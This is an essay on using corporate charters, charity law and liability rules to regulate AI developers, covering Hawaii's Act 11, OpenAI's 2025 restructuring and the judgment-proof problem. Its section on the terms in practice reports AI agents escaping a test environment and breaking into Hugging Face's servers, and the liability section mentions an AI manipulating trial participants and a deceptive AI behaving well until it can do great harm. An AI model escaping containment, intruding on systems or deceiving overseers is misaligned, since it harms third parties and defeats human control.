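An earlier draft of the bill would have revoked every power of Hawaii's companies and then granted most of them again. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 238-26* (2026) records that the conference committee dropped this approach. The state's attorney general, Anne Lopez, had called the approach dangerous in testimony filed alongside Ando's. She also thought the bill "likely impossible to defend" while *Citizens United* stands. She said the bill singled out speech about elections and might place an unconstitutional condition on companies' other benefits.

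Montana voters approved their state's version, Initiative 194, by 65 percent to 34 on 3 November 2026, according to The Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The initiative bars corporations from spending to influence elections and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it. After *Citizens United*, Montana's supreme court upheld the state's 1912 ban on corporate campaign spending, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2012 without hearing argument. Because the 1912 law was an ordinary prohibition, supporters of the new one stress that it takes a different legal route.

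### Whether a power differs from a right

Moore compares a corporation without the power to spend on politics to a person, who cannot fly by flapping their arms. Even if the Supreme Court declared a constitutional right to fly, people still could not do it. The comparison fails because a company that lacks the legal power to buy a political advertisement can still pay for one, so Hawaii needs penalties to stop it.

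Wesley Hohfeld distinguished between powers and liberties. If Hawaii withheld only a power, the company's contract with a television station would be void. By punishing the company for paying the station, Hawaii also imposes a duty not to pay and so removes a liberty. The laws that the First Amendment restrains are usually ones that remove liberties, whatever a legislature calls them.

Moore also relies on a footnote by Justice Antonin Scalia in *Citizens United*. Scalia wrote that even if the common law once treated corporate political spending as ultra vires, this would not show that a state could suppress spending that a charter authorises. Moore infers that a state may treat unauthorised spending as void without First Amendment review. This does not follow, because Scalia discussed only authorised spending.

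The theory's implications are also hard to accept. If withholding a power never raised a free speech issue, a state could withhold from corporations the power to criticise its governor or publish a newspaper. Hawaii and Montana exempt the news media, but on Moore's reasoning they would not have to. Buccola's account seems to have the same consequence, since he holds that the First Amendment protects only the speech a corporation has the power to make.

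Opponents argue that the Act burdens people as well as companies. Owen Yeates, a lawyer for one of the plaintiffs, told Reason that individuals use corporations to exercise their own rights (*Hawaii's end run around 'Citizens United' faces a First Amendment roadblock*, 2026). *Hawaii Governor Signs First-of-Its-Kind Legislation to Circumvent Citizens United*, from the law firm Holtzman Vogel, makes the same objection. Moore's position is harder to defend because he reads *Citizens United* as protecting the combined rights of the citizens who formed the organisation. If the right belongs to those citizens, the state cannot remove it by redesigning the organisation through which they exercise it. Like other derivative claims to speech, this one is stronger for a small advocacy group than for a listed company.

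Hawaii's legislature also defended Act 11 by comparing it to the federal ban on electioneering by charities, which courts have upheld because charities receive tax advantages. Companies chartered in Hawaii also receive tax advantages, along with limited liability. But a charity can usually set up an affiliate that speaks freely, as long as the affiliate isn't funded by tax-deductible donations. Under Act 11, people who want to pool money for an election have to use a political committee or a party, and in *Citizens United* the Supreme Court rejected separate committees as a substitute for a corporation's own speech.

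Supporters have serious legal backing. According to the Center for American Progress, Aviam Soifer, a former dean of the University of Hawaii's law school, wrote to Governor Green that states have exercised this authority for over two centuries with the Supreme Court's approval. That history is real, but the old charters limited companies to a line of business and did not respond to a constitutional ruling protecting one kind of speech. A judge is likely to notice that Hawaii's legislature discusses such a ruling in its findings.

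### The lawsuits

The Grassroot Institute of Hawaii, a think tank that comments on ballot measures, sued over Act 11 on 5 June. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce followed in September. Judge Leslie Kobayashi is hearing both cases. She heard argument in the first on 13 October, then cancelled a November hearing in the second and said she would decide from the written briefs. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), which is kept by supporters of the Act, reports that she had not ruled on either request to block the law by 13 November.

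Opponents of Montana's initiative prohibiting corporate spending sued on election night, before the Associated Press called the result. The plaintiffs include policy groups and the state Republican Party. The party is not a corporation, but it says the measure will cost it the corporate money that supports its candidates (Winger, 2026, *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative That Prohibits Corporations from Spending*). The complaint cites *Citizens United* 11 times. Moore thinks the dispute could reach the Supreme Court.

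Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, has refused to defend Initiative 194 (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*), and the group that sponsored it has asked to defend it instead (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban on corporate*). In Hawaii, Lopez's office has defended the Act she warned against, but her term ends on 7 December and the governor is replacing her. Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urged state senators to ask the nominee, Matthew Dvonch, his position on the Act.

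### What would carry over to AI safety

Hawaii and Montana turned to the powers they grant corporations because the Supreme Court had blocked direct limits on companies' election spending. The Court has not blocked direct limits on training or releasing dangerous models, so a state does not need concession theory to require safety testing. It can require testing of anyone who builds a model, as it requires safety checks of anyone who runs a chemical plant.

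If both states lose, most safety conditions would be unaffected. A ruling that states may not use charters to suppress political speech would not stop a state from requiring developers to guard their model weights. It would matter more for conditions that restrict or compel speech, such as a ban on publishing certain research or an order to publish risk assessments. The state would have to justify those conditions much as if it had imposed them by ordinary law.

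If the states win, a legislature could argue by analogy that it may deny companies the power to train models above a certain size unless an evaluator approves. The analogy is imperfect because people in Hawaii who cannot spend through a company may still spend their own money on elections, while researchers depend on organisations to train frontier models. Withholding the power from every organisation would in practice ban the activity, and the state would have to justify the ban by the danger of the models rather than by its role in creating companies.

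Voiding an act afterward also does much less for safety than for contracts, because a court can free a television station from a void contract but cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The ultra vires rule is more useful for stopping an act beforehand. Hawaii's general corporation law allows a shareholder to ask a court to stop an act beyond the company's powers, and the attorney general can also challenge one. A charter condition on model releases could give both a way to intervene in advance, whereas California's SB 53 mainly provides for penalties after a violation.

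Charter conditions are better suited to setting who makes decisions within a company. State corporate law already sets directors' duties and the votes needed for a merger. It could also require a developer's board to have a safety committee with the power to halt a release, which would regulate how the company decides without dictating what it says. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed to governance conditions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

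### Companies chartered in other states

Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco but hold Delaware charters. California did not create either company, so it cannot argue that it granted their powers. Lopez considered this problem "logically and legally fatal" to Hawaii's bill. She noted that if Hawaii could bind only its own corporations, companies chartered elsewhere might be the only ones still able to spend on its elections.

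The legislature responded with a rule in Act 11 that gives out-of-state corporations no greater rights than local ones and treats any that spend on a Hawaii election as doing business there. If a final judgment limits this rule in any respect, even for a single company, the whole Act becomes invalid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce stresses in *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) that the Act reaches organisations formed outside Hawaii, including the Chamber. A narrow ruling in the Chamber's favour on that point could therefore invalidate the Act for local corporations too.

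Lopez's objection would have made little sense under the law of 1869, when the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia* that a state could refuse to recognise a corporation from another state, or admit it on whatever terms the state chose. Later decisions removed most of this authority. Buccola reads them as mainly condemning discrimination against out-of-state companies, and suggests that a state which withholds a power from its own companies may be able to deny that power to out-of-state ones too. He presents this as more speculative than his claim about a state's own corporations.

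Buccola also describes a less direct method, in which the host state regulates how outside companies make decisions. The state might, for example, make directors personally liable to shareholders for political donations that the shareholders had not unanimously approved. A state could adapt this to AI by making directors liable for releasing a model against the advice of the company's safety staff. The obstacle is the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the chartering state governs relations between a company's directors and its shareholders. Buccola notes that many lawyers regard the doctrine as only a custom, and that some states already depart from it. Delaware's Supreme Court, however, treats it as a constitutional principle.

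Delaware itself could impose safety conditions on the companies it charters, but it would risk losing those companies, and it earns a large share of its revenue from incorporation. Tesla moved its charter from Delaware to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. An AI developer could similarly leave to avoid safety conditions if its shareholders agreed. An ordinary safety statute such as SB 53 avoids this problem because it applies to developers regardless of which state chartered them.

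### Federal charters

A federal charter would prevent companies from escaping a condition by moving to another state. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, James Madison proposed giving Congress an express power to grant charters, but the delegates did not adopt it. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court held that Congress could nevertheless charter a bank to carry out its other powers. President William Howard Taft asked Congress for a federal incorporation law in 1910, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader campaigned for mandatory federal charters in the 1970s.

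Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, introduced in 2018 but never passed, is the best-known recent proposal to attach conditions to corporate charters. It would have required companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to obtain a federal charter. Employees would have elected at least 40 percent of the directors, and directors would have had to consider the interests of workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Political spending would have needed the approval of 75 percent of both directors and shareholders. The government could have revoked the charter of a company that repeatedly broke the law.

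The chartering of national banks offers a working model for AI. The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official, reviews a proposed bank's managers, capital and business plan before granting a charter, then supervises the bank while it operates. A comparable office could examine an AI developer's security and testing before the developer began a large training run. Unlike Hawaii's registration office, this office would need the staff and authority to judge what applicants intended to do.

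Federal chartering would extend the reach of a safety condition, but the constitutional limits would remain, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. It would also fit concession theory poorly, because Anthropic and OpenAI already exist under Delaware law and Congress could not claim to have created them. If Congress required them to get a federal charter before training another frontier model, the charter would in effect be a licence, and Congress would have to justify it by the model's risks.

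## Safety conditions written into OpenAI's corporate structure

OpenAI's corporate charter already contains a safety condition, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained in October 2025 without any new statute. They could do so because OpenAI began as a charity and wanted to reorganise its business to raise capital more easily.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and created a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary, and a cap limited investors' profits. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the whole business, leaving the nonprofit to support projects in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In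 a May letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

OpenAI completed the reorganisation, which it called a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, OpenAI Group, and Microsoft received 27 percent. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. In return, OpenAI accepted the commitments listed in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

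### Authority over charities

Shareholders can sue if a company's directors misuse its money, but a charity has no shareholders and the people it serves usually can't sue, so American states leave such suits mainly to the attorney general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Bonta relied on a California statute that makes him responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. His authority did not depend on California having created OpenAI, so he avoided the problem Hawaii has with companies chartered elsewhere.

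The legal case against the first plan was that the nonprofit held control of the business for the public. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI employees, noted that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity. The letter argued that control was so important to this purpose that giving it up would breach a duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. No court ruled on this argument, but a lawsuit based on it could have delayed the recapitalisation for months.

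Attorneys general could not use charity law in the same way against a company founded for profit. Anthropic, for example, has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its investors never gave their money to charity, so if it reorganised its shares, a state would have no charitable assets to protect and could not threaten a comparable lawsuit. Even at OpenAI, this authority depends on the nonprofit keeping control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that under the first plan the attorneys general would have had no power to oversee the new company through charity law. Founders can avoid such conditions by never setting up a charity, so charity law is a poor way to decide which developers must accept them.

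### What OpenAI agreed to

Under the most important term, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, its legal charter, must require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". For example, if more testing would delay a profitable release, directors may not count the lost revenue as a reason to skip the testing. They may consider profit on other matters, such as lobbying. The memorandum does not define safety and security issues, and the duty sets no level of safety that a model must reach. A director who sincerely believed that an early release would benefit humanity could vote for it.

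Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its tax filings. The memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not to its tax forms, which reduces the legal significance of the change.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require measures to reduce a model's risks and can halt its release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. Because the committee belongs to the nonprofit, OpenAI Group must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's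 powers.

The nonprofit also holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can remove them too, and the company needs its written approval to change the mission. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Nearly the same people sit on both boards, however, which weakens the nonprofit's control. The memorandum required only that, within a year, one director besides Kolter serve solely on the nonprofit's board.

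A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides whether a director has such an interest, which makes the requirement a weak safeguard when, for instance, a director runs another company that buys OpenAI's products.

The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material reduction in its own rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The office can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet the office every quarter. The memorandum gives Bonta no veto, so if he opposed a change, he would have three weeks to negotiate or go to court.

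The memorandum sets no fines for breach, but disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, which could presumably order OpenAI to comply. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order stopping a release would matter far more than the $1 million penalties in SB 53. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information, and he reserved all his other rights. He could also use charity law against the nonprofit's directors if, for example, the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

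### What an ordinary public benefit corporation owes

Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations requires much less of directors. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation who weighed lost profits against a safety test would be doing what the statute requires. In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain stressed that directors have no primary duty to the mission unless the company's charter adds one. Any developer could adopt a duty as strict as OpenAI's by adding it to its charter.

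Enforcement is also weaker. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth of shares. People who might be harmed by a released model cannot sue under this statute, and neither can an attorney general acting for the public. The statute also does not require public reports on the mission, whereas OpenAI Group must publish one every year.

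### Waiver, bargain or regulation

Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, called the outcome a settlement in the title of the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025). The classification matters for later disputes because OpenAI might argue that the states forced it to accept oversight, or a state might argue that OpenAI has given up its right to object to safety rules.

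The memorandum is not a general waiver of OpenAI's liberties. It mentions no constitutional right and reserves each side's rights in any other transaction or lawsuit, so OpenAI could still challenge SB 53 on free speech grounds. The nonprofit also probably had no liberty to give up, because the old structure already required it to put the mission ahead of profit throughout the business. In Wesley Hohfeld's terms, that requirement was a duty. The recapitalisation narrowed it to safety and security decisions, which left OpenAI freer to pursue profit than it had been before the negotiations.

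"Bargain" describes the agreement better, since Bonta gave up an objection and OpenAI accepted conditions. People often settle disputes to avoid being sued, and such settlements seem fair, despite the pressure to agree, when the other side has reasonable grounds to sue and asks for something connected to the dispute. The safety terms meet this standard because they protect the purpose for which the nonprofit holds its assets. The promise to keep both headquarters in California is harder to defend. It may help Bonta supervise those assets, but the memorandum also emphasizes jobs and tax revenue, which have little to do with OpenAI's charitable purpose.

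The terms also work like regulation, because they give public officials continuing oversight of how OpenAI makes safety decisions. But no legislature voted on them, and they bind only OpenAI. Its consent cannot justify imposing the same terms on a company that has not consented.

### Too weak, or a gain

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the terms were too weak. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). CalMatters reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked for details of how it would protect the foundation's independence (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed the agreement, saying it would better protect Americans while leaving the company enough flexibility to compete (Office of Senator Chris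 Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI and its claim to all profits above the investors' cap. It also gained a financial reason to favour speed, because it will receive extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI Group must publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. That promise is not legally binding, because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

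These judgments differ partly because they use different baselines. The terms are clearly stronger than those of the December 2024 plan and weaker than those of the old structure. Weissman's objection is harder to assess from the documents, because it concerns whether the nonprofit's directors will use their powers.

### The terms in practice

The nonprofit has used some of those powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging, but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in.

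A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain questions whether the company considered only its mission in making these decisions. Outsiders cannot tell, partly because OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

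The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally. The committee's remit also includes model development, but its members are part-time directors, and as of September there was no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without such staff, the directors could hardly follow thousands of agents from day to day.

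On 9 September, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, accepts that his appointment met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining.

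Bonta's office evidently did not get all the information it wanted from the memorandum's regular meetings. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September, and on 16 November the state sued the foundation and the company. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered Bonta's subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

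*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither law depends on OpenAI's charitable origins, so California could bring similar claims against a developer founded for profit.

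## Limited liability and the cost of catastrophes

If an AI developer's model caused $10 trillion of damage, the developer would owe far more than it could pay. Its shareholders would lose their investments, but limited liability means they would not owe the rest. Unless taxpayers stepped in, the victims would bear most of the loss. Some critics regard limited liability as a privilege and argue that a company that accepts it has weaker grounds for objecting to safety regulation. The argument depends partly on how much of the loss victims would still bear if shareholders lacked this protection.

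### Who pays when a company cannot

Limited liability stops a company's creditors from collecting its debts from its shareholders. It does not cap the company's own debts or protect executives and engineers from lawsuits over wrongs they commit themselves. If the damages exceed the company's assets, it usually enters bankruptcy. Lenders with a claim on particular property, such as a data centre, can take the value of that property first. People the company injured then share what is left with its other creditors.

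A company's assets may fall far short of what it owes its victims, as the case of the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville shows. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) reports that the company's reorganisation put $1.7 billion, most of its value, into a trust for its victims. The trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion.

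### Why a company spends too little on safety

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court might order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained why such a party takes too little care. In a simplified version of his model, x is a company's yearly spending on care, p(x) is the chance of a disaster that year, H is the harm a disaster would do and A is the company's assets. More spending makes a disaster less likely. Society does best if the company chooses x to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

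x + p(x)H

A company that must pay for any harm it causes, and cares only about its own money, instead minimises

x + p(x)min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the company could pay for all the harm, the two formulas would be identical. If it could not, it would treat a disaster costing ten times its assets exactly like one that merely bankrupted it.

Suppose that H is $10 trillion. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) cites a higher estimate, $16 trillion, for what COVID-19 cost the United States. The developer has $1 trillion in assets, and the chance of a disaster is 0.1 percent a year. A precaution costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance.

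| Whose loss | Loss in a disaster | Expected yearly loss without the precaution | Expected yearly loss with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| The company | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The company and its shareholders, if victims could collect $3 trillion | $3 trillion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

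The precaution is clearly worthwhile for society, but it would save the company only a quarter of what it costs, so the company declines it. Even if victims could collect another $2 trillion from shareholders, it would still cost more than it saved the company and its shareholders. It would make financial sense for them only if they had more than $4 trillion at stake.

A judgment-proof company may also take on projects it should avoid altogether. Suppose this developer's work brings in $4 billion a year and benefits nobody else. Even with the precaution, the work costs society $7 billion a year, counting the precaution and the expected harm. The developer goes ahead because, without the precaution, it expects to lose only $1 billion a year.

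These figures are for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Shavell found that negligence gives a judgment-proof party a stronger reason to be careful, because taking care removes its liability instead of just making it less likely. If courts treated the $2 billion precaution as part of reasonable care, a developer with $3 trillion at stake would buy it to avoid an expected bill of $3 billion, but one with only $1 trillion at stake would still decline.

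The model leaves out reasons to take care that are unrelated to damages. A catastrophe might kill the developer's executives, and a much smaller accident could end their careers. But an executive's personal stake is tiny compared with the harm to everyone else.

### The case for limited liability

Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, deny that limited liability is a gift from the state. They think companies would write it into their contracts if the law did not provide it. They also point out that most people who put money into a business risk only that money. If a bank lends $100 to a partnership that buries toxic waste, it may lose the $100, but it does not have to pay for the clean-up.

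Their main argument concerns listed companies, which raise money from strangers. Someone who invests a little in each of 50 companies doesn't need to watch any of them closely. Without limited liability, each of those holdings would put the investor's entire wealth at risk, so spreading money around would increase the danger. Investors would have to watch the managers and one another closely, since the richest investors would pay the most. A share would be worth less to a rich buyer than to a poor one, so there would be no single market price reflecting what investors know about the company. Takeovers, which help to remove bad managers, would also become harder. Managers would reject some risky projects that were worthwhile on average, such as new products.

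Easterbrook and Fischel accept that this defence is weaker for accident victims. A lender can charge a risky company more interest, but someone the company injures never had a chance to negotiate. Easterbrook and Fischel call this a real cost and argue that insurance reduces it. Diversified shareholders may not care whether one company fails, but its managers do, so managers have a reason to buy insurance, even for losses beyond the company's own assets. This argument is plausible for a firm with a fleet of trucks but much less so for catastrophes, and Easterbrook and Fischel concede that companies may not insure against extremely large losses and that policies exclude very large ones.

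Courts occasionally make shareholders pay a company's debts despite limited liability, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Nearly all these cases involve companies with few owners, including subsidiaries with a single parent company. Easterbrook and Fischel think this makes sense, because limited liability has fewer benefits in such companies and gives their owners a stronger incentive to take risks. A large technology company therefore could not be sure of escaping liability by moving its most dangerous training runs into a poorly funded subsidiary.

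### Making shareholders pay their share

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay whatever damages the company cannot, in proportion to their shareholding. Shareholders would keep limited liability for debts to lenders and others who deal with the company by contract. In one of their examples, a wealthy investor owns 5 percent of a hotel company, and a fire causes damage that exceeds the company's assets by $200 million. The investor would owe $10 million under the proportional rule, but could owe the full $200 million if each shareholder were liable for the whole amount, as partners are.

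The proportional rule answers much of Easterbrook and Fischel's argument about share prices, because one shareholder's bill no longer depends on how rich the others are. But shareholders might still sell on hearing of a disaster. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims or when managers first learned that claims were very likely, whichever came first. They accept that some small companies would close, but argue that victims had in effect been subsidising those companies.

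In the $10 trillion example, the unpaid damages come to $9 trillion. If the developer's shares were worth $1 trillion before the disaster, someone with $1,000 of shares would owe $9,000, and someone with $1 million would owe $9 million. Many small savers could pay, but many large shareholders would go bankrupt, so victims would collect much less than $9 trillion.

Collecting from so many people would also be difficult. LoPucki objects in *Against Limited Liability* that the proportional rule would require thousands of lawsuits, and proposes instead to make whoever controls a company liable for the harm it does. This might work for a developer with a controlling founder, although no founder could pay $9 trillion. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor, argued in 1992 that shares in hazardous companies would end up with investors whom victims could not easily sue. A single state would also struggle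 to impose the proportional rule, because its courts often lack jurisdiction over shareholders who live elsewhere.

Schley calls limited liability a "phantom problem" and asks where all the uncompensated victims are. Johns-Manville's victims are one example. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that the number of bankruptcies understates the problem because victims settle for what they can get. If a company with $3 billion causes $10 billion of harm, its victims may accept $2.5 billion, and the company survives.

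### Evidence from polluters and bankers

In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used a change in the law to test whether people take more risks when they have less to lose. A 1998 Supreme Court decision made parent companies harder to sue over the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The decision mattered most where lower courts had been more willing to hold parents liable, so Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries in those places with subsidiaries elsewhere, before and after the decision. They found that the stronger protection for parents increased toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. The subsidiaries apparently spent less on equipment to reduce pollution, as the judgment-proof model predicts, and do not seem to have produced more goods.

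*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could be personally liable for some of their banks' losses. States had passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only in new marriages. A banker who married after such a law therefore had less to lose than one who married before it. Banks run by the men with less to lose borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

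Koudijs and colleagues found no sign that these banks also did more good by financing bold investments, as a defender of limited liability might expect. They looked at whether about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census had adopted steam power, which was expensive to install. Manufacturers used steam more in counties with more bank capital, but whether the bankers had married before or after the laws made no difference.

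Extending liability seems to have the opposite effect. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examined a 2008 court ruling that made it harder for companies to escape certain clean-up costs through bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. After the ruling, companies that were close to bankruptcy and released the chemicals involved paid more to borrow and polluted less.

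This is good evidence that limited liability makes companies less careful, and the study of bankers is especially relevant because it concerns the decision-makers' own wealth. But in each case the law changed who paid for losses that someone could at least partly afford. The studies do not show that shareholder liability would make a developer careful about a loss many times larger than everything its shareholders own.

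### Near misses and insurance

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that American courts should apply strict liability to frontier AI developers, as they do to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Under negligence law, a court asks whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. It would similarly ask whether an AI developer took the usual precautions, but probably not whether the developer should have released the model at all.

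Weil recognises that strict liability alone would not deter the worst disasters, because once a company is bankrupt, it loses nothing more as the harm grows. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done much more. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and for the risk of catastrophe that the episode revealed.

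This works only if near misses are common. Suppose plaintiffs could collect at most $100 billion in one case. A developer would then take full account of a $10 trillion catastrophe only if there were about 100 near misses for every catastrophe. Weil acknowledges that liability would not be enough if there were only about ten near misses per catastrophe, and that a deceptive AI system might behave well until it could do great harm. Companies could also challenge large awards. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that due process, which protects companies too, rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation.

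A judgment-proof company has little reason to insure voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses it would never bear. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering harm they couldn't pay for anyway. If the law required full cover and insurers could observe how careful a company was, the company would take the right amount of care. The developer in the $10 trillion example would pay a premium of $10 billion a year without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so it would spend $2 billion on the precaution. But if insurers couldn't tell whether the developer had taken the precaution, it might take even less care than it would without insurance, since it would no longer be risking its own money.

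In a more recent article, Weil supports compulsory insurance and argues that insurers would charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, but accepts that no insurer could pay for a $10 trillion disaster. Insurers would themselves be judgment-proof, so their premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks. Weil proposes that the state should oversee those risks directly, and that every frontier developer might have to pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes. American nuclear operators already share the cost of accidents in this way under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

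Sharing the cost would give developers a reason to police one another. If five developers each had $1 trillion and all would lose it in the same disaster, the $2 billion precaution would reduce each one's expected loss by $0.5 billion, or $2.5 billion in total. None would buy it alone, but all could gain by splitting the cost.

### Proposals in 2026

Politicians in both American parties now want AI developers to face more liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stan reported that the draft Senate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe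 models also includes a duty of care for AI companies.

The most detailed proposal on catastrophes is a model bill, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. Victims would not have to prove the model was defective, and a developer could not defend itself by arguing the model acted on its own. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. Developers that publish their model weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

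This would help victims of a $1 billion accident, since a large developer could pay. But the bill's summary does not mention compulsory insurance, so the bill would do much less to deter a disaster that exceeded the developer's assets. It might even weaken deterrence in some cases, because a developer that owed damages no matter how careful it had been would lose the extra incentive to take care that a negligence rule provides.

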